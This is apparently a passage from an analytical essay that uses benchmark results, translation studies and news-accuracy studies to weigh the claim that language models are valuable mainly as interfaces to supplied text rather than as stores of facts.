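*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models in several ways. In the closed-book part, the models answered 2,104 short questions from memory, all with answers in Wikipedia. In another part they wrote longer answers using only a supplied document, and in a third they could search the web. The table shows how often some of the models failed.

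| Answers that failed, per cent | From memory | Document supplied | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 31 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 26 | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 30 | 22 |
| o3 | 43 | 64 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69 | 38 | 27 |
| GPT-5 mini | 84 | 42 | 32 |
| Average of all 15 | 60 | 44 | 30 |

On average, the models failed twice as often when answering from memory as when using search, but this comparison is rough because each test has different questions. The researchers made the closed-book questions hard by choosing less popular topics and keeping questions that open models had got wrong. The document task is strict because a long answer makes many statements, and any of them may lack support. That may be why four of the 15 models, including o3, did worse with a document than from memory. Software marked the answers, and the test comes from Google, whose models took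 the first two places overall.

Across models, the failure rate ranged from 24 to 84 per cent from memory, but only from 16 to 40 per cent with search. GPT-5 mini had very little stored knowledge, yet with search it did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a great deal. A model can therefore be good at using sources without storing many facts, as the interface view requires.

The two kinds of error also have different causes. A model answering from memory often doesn't have the fact. *HACK* (2025) reports that, even when asked repeatedly, the models it tested never gave the right answer to about 30 per cent of the questions in one trivia collection and 62 per cent of those in Natural Questions. How often a model guesses when it lacks a fact is a separate matter. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a hard closed-book test, GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of questions correctly. Its hallucination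 rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining, was 81 per cent, so it was wrong on about 49 per cent of all questions (0.61 × 0.81). Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 per cent correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26 per cent, so it was wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions and mostly declined the rest.

When the user supplies the document, the model can still attach a figure to the wrong year, drop a condition, or add something from memory. Learning more facts in training would not prevent these mistakes, because the facts are already in the document. In the tests of research reports, models overstated many conclusions even when given the full documents.

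### A model that has never learned a name

The most direct test of the separation is an experiment by Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. Before training, they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with labels such as PERSON184, using the same label for the same name throughout a document. They trained small models from scratch on this text, and matching models on text with the names left in. When someone asks a model trained on labels a question, software replaces the names in the question and the supplied text with labels, then puts the names back into the answer.

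The models trained on labels were close to guessing without a source, but they beat their counterparts when given one. In the largest run, on 20 billion tokens, the label-trained model answered 56.7 per cent of questions about a supplied passage correctly, against 49.8 per cent for its counterpart, and was better at spotting unsupported statements (80.3 against 70.4). When the software had to find passages in Wikipedia first, a version trained on half as much text scored 63.4 on trivia questions, against 52.8, and declined to answer more often when the evidence was thin.

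These models are tiny and needed further training for each test, so the result may not hold for models the size of a commercial chatbot. It still shows that a language model can lose most of its facts about particular people and places and get better at working from a source. This is the best available evidence for the weak claim about interfaces.

The experiment removed only one sort of knowledge. A model still learns what elections are from text about PERSON3 winning one in a country identified only by a label. The researchers also left in numbers, dates and the words "he" and "she", so they expected their models to pick up associations about gender.

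### Two nurses and a world record

Those associations alone can spoil a translation. For their Last Translation Benchmark, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 examples that leading systems fail to translate correctly. One is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", to be translated into Czech.

The English word "nurse" does not show whether the person is a man or a woman. The usual Czech word, *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister", and the words for "two" and "new" must be feminine to agree with it. To choose the right word in a sentence about two new nurses who hold a men's record, the translator has to work out that the record is for a race and that only men hold men's records, so both nurses must be men. The sentence mentions the record, but the translator needs knowledge of the world to know who can hold it.

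Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose the feminine word for "nurses". Google's version used *sestry* alone, so it could also be about two sisters. The human translator wrote *dva noví zdravotníci* ("two new health workers"), which is a little broader than "nurses" but uses the masculine form, as it should for two men.

The systems almost certainly had the knowledge they needed. Each example in the collection comes with rules that describe the trap, such as a warning against *sestra* here. On average, language models passed 7.3 per cent of the examples when they saw only the text and 89.8 per cent when they also saw the rules. Some rules nearly state the answer, which accounts for part of the increase. When the models wrote their own rules before translating, they passed only 13 per cent, so they were poor at noticing the difficulty themselves.

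Other examples require knowledge of a custom. A Korean shopkeeper calls an elderly customer *halmeoni*, literally "grandmother", as a sign of respect. Most systems wrote "Grandma", which makes the customer a relative, where the human translator wrote "ma'am". Zouhar and colleagues had a language model label the sources of difficulty across the collection, and about 30 per cent of the labels concern knowledge of this sort, including slang, conventions and cultural references. The sentences are the hardest that several hundred contributors could find, and nearly all of the systems on display had to fail on each one, so the pass rates are little guide to how well systems translate everyday letters.

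Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HardMTBench*, come closer to ordinary professional work, with 10,000 pairs of Chinese and English texts from 12 fields such as law, medicine and history. Three of the systems they tested belong to one family, Tencent's Hy-MT2, and differ mainly in size. Here are their scores out of 100 for Chinese to English, with GPT-5.5 for comparison:

| | General sentences | Specialist texts |
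|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2, 1.8 billion parameters | 90.6 | 78.2 |
| Hy-MT2, 7 billion | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| Hy-MT2, 30 billion | 93.5 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9 | 91.4 |

The smallest Hy-MT2 model scored only 3 points below the largest on general sentences, but 10 points below it on specialist texts. Stored knowledge is probably not the whole explanation, because larger models are better at most things. Still, the results by field also suggest that knowledge matters. Averaged over 22 systems and both directions, the score was 76 for history and 92 for finance. Historical texts are full of personal names, old official titles and period words, which a translator must either know or look up. The systems used the expected term only 45 per cent of the time in history, although this count rejects every paraphrase, even a good one.

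Summarising also requires knowledge of the subject. A model can't pick out which of forty findings a doctor needs without some knowledge of medicine. A model that is given the source doesn't have to remember what it contains, but still has to know enough to understand it.

### When training overrides the page

What a model knows can also interfere with its use as an interface. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and its member the BBC, includes an example from late May 2025, about five weeks after Pope Francis died. Journalists at the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Microsoft's Copilot who the pope was. It named Francis, and then gave the date of his death. In another answer, Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as something that might still happen, although the White House page it cited had the correct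 information.

Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. What the model learned in training disagrees with the text in its context, and the model follows its training. A language model computes one set of probabilities for the next word from both its parameters and its context, with no separate place for what the page says. For twelve years, text about the current pope was about Francis, and one line on a fetched page has to outweigh all of that. The nurses are a small case of the same conflict, in which a strong habit of pairing "nurse" with *sestra* outweighed a clue four words later.

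The labelled models of Cohen and colleagues suggest how much a model's prior knowledge interferes with its reading, because a model that knows nothing about PERSON184 has no knowledge that could conflict with the page. Their gain of about 7 points on supplied passages gives a rough idea of the size of this effect, although the labels may also help by making it easier to follow one person through a text.

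Always following the page over the model's own knowledge would not be ideal either. The personnel manager who pasted in the 2024 text of the AI Act would have benefited from a model with information about the changed date. The problem with the Copilot answer is that the page had newer information than the model, and the reply did not show the reader that the two disagreed.

### Search as the middle case

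Retrieval should help with facts that change. The EBU and BBC study is the largest test of this for news. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reports where possible, then judged 2,709 answers.

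Forty-five per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common. In 31 per cent of answers, the cited page did not support the claim, or the assistant gave no source or a misleading one. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20 per cent, and missing context in 14 per cent. Answers to questions about changing events were the worst. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

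The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), made the result sound worse than it was, because an accurate answer with a missing link also counts towards the 45 per cent. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, which raised the average a good deal. The other three assistants together had them in about a third. The judges also worked for the organisations whose reports the assistants were using, and those organisations were pressing for regulation. Even so, a fifth of the answers had serious inaccuracies, which is a poor result for assistants that could look things up.

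The examples in the study fall into three groups, which need different remedies.

Some errors came from retrieving unsuitable sources. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment when asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. A better search engine, or a rule to prefer recent pages, would prevent many of these errors.

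In other cases, the assistant had the right page but misread it. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to goods including "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister to President Zelensky, although the source had the right name.

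A third group of problems came from the wording. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source had suggested that he lacked preparation. Perplexity rewrote a union leader's sentence about pay cuts but kept the quotation marks. The assistants' confident tone also belongs in this group. They declined to answer only 0.5 per cent of questions, and according to OpenAI research cited in the report, training rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty.

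The study did not count its errors this way, so the sizes of the groups are unknown. Results from Cohen and colleagues' small models give a hint. Their ordinary model scored 86.1 when the search had fetched the passage with the answer and 54.3 when it had not, so in that test failed searches did more harm than misreading. But the search engine is responsible only for the errors of finding. The other two groups are failures of faithfulness, which an interface to texts is supposed to be good at.

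The assistants were improving. In the BBC's set of answers, the share with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since the BBC ran a similar test six months earlier. The EBU hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

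In a smaller test from 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed the answers to 22 of the questions in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated facts as current, and presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

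The American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled in June 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, explains that the chatbots did better than the search engines overall, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Because the false claim was in the user's own question, a tool that faithfully worked within that question would have left the user misinformed.

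### Willison changes his advice

In 2023 Willison warned people against using chatbots as search engines. In April 2025 he concluded that AI-assisted search now worked for research, and that September he wrote that his warning had been "great advice for several years" but no longer held. He called ChatGPT with GPT-5 shockingly good at this kind of research. The model could now run searches, read the results and search again, so it no longer had to answer from memory.

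His remaining complaint is that answers are hard to check. Google's AI Mode showed him that it was running five searches but not which ones, and he relies on seeing the searches to judge the answer. In August 2026 he discussed Promptwatch tracking data in which the share of ChatGPT's searches restricted to a particular website rose from under 1 per cent to 16 or 17. OpenAI had announced only that answers would be more reliable, and it keeps its instructions to the model hidden, so he could not confirm how the search had changed. He also repeated a point from Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check online information, that an answer may be wrong because the model correctly summarised a page that was wrong.

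The new advice fits the old principle quite well, because the facts still come from outside the model. But the model now also needs knowledge to choose what to search for and which pages to rely on, choices that users make themselves when they paste in a document.

### A theorem and a day's work

Anyone who makes the strong claim that language models are valuable mainly as interfaces also has to explain results that come neither from phrasing nor from recall. The clearest example is in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs if they are arranged as two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved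 this conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

The model cannot have recalled the answer, since nobody had found it in 80 years. The interface also contributed little, because the question fits in a sentence and mathematicians had always understood it. This example contradicts the view that language models add no new capabilities and only make it quicker to carry out an idea.

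Software tasks give a broader measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, a model can complete on half its attempts. In March 2025 that was about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Someone can describe a task of that length in a page or less. The model does the rest, including running the code, finding out why it fails and trying something else.

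Defenders of the strong claim can reply that these abilities would be of little use if nobody could ask for them, and the effect of instruction tuning on GPT-3's summaries gives this reply some support. But the reply shows only that the interface is necessary, which is less than the strong claim needs. A telephone is necessary for phoning a doctor, but it isn't the valuable part of the call.

Another reply is that models still rely heavily on recall, using methods from earlier papers to write a proof and millions of existing programs in the training data to write a new one. That is probably true, but it means the results depend on knowledge the model has absorbed, which the strong claim was meant to play down. It also doesn't help to count the reasoning as part of the interface, on the grounds that everything between a request and its result is translation. That definition would make a hired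 mathematician an interface too, so the claim could no longer be false.

The best reply is that few people ask for theorems. Most want a letter improved, a form explained or a recipe changed, and a model that couldn't prove anything new might be almost as useful to them. The strong claim would then describe typical users rather than the technology, and it would need a date, because people may hand over longer tasks as models become able to finish them. It would also have to account for people who ask a chatbot for information or advice without supplying a source.
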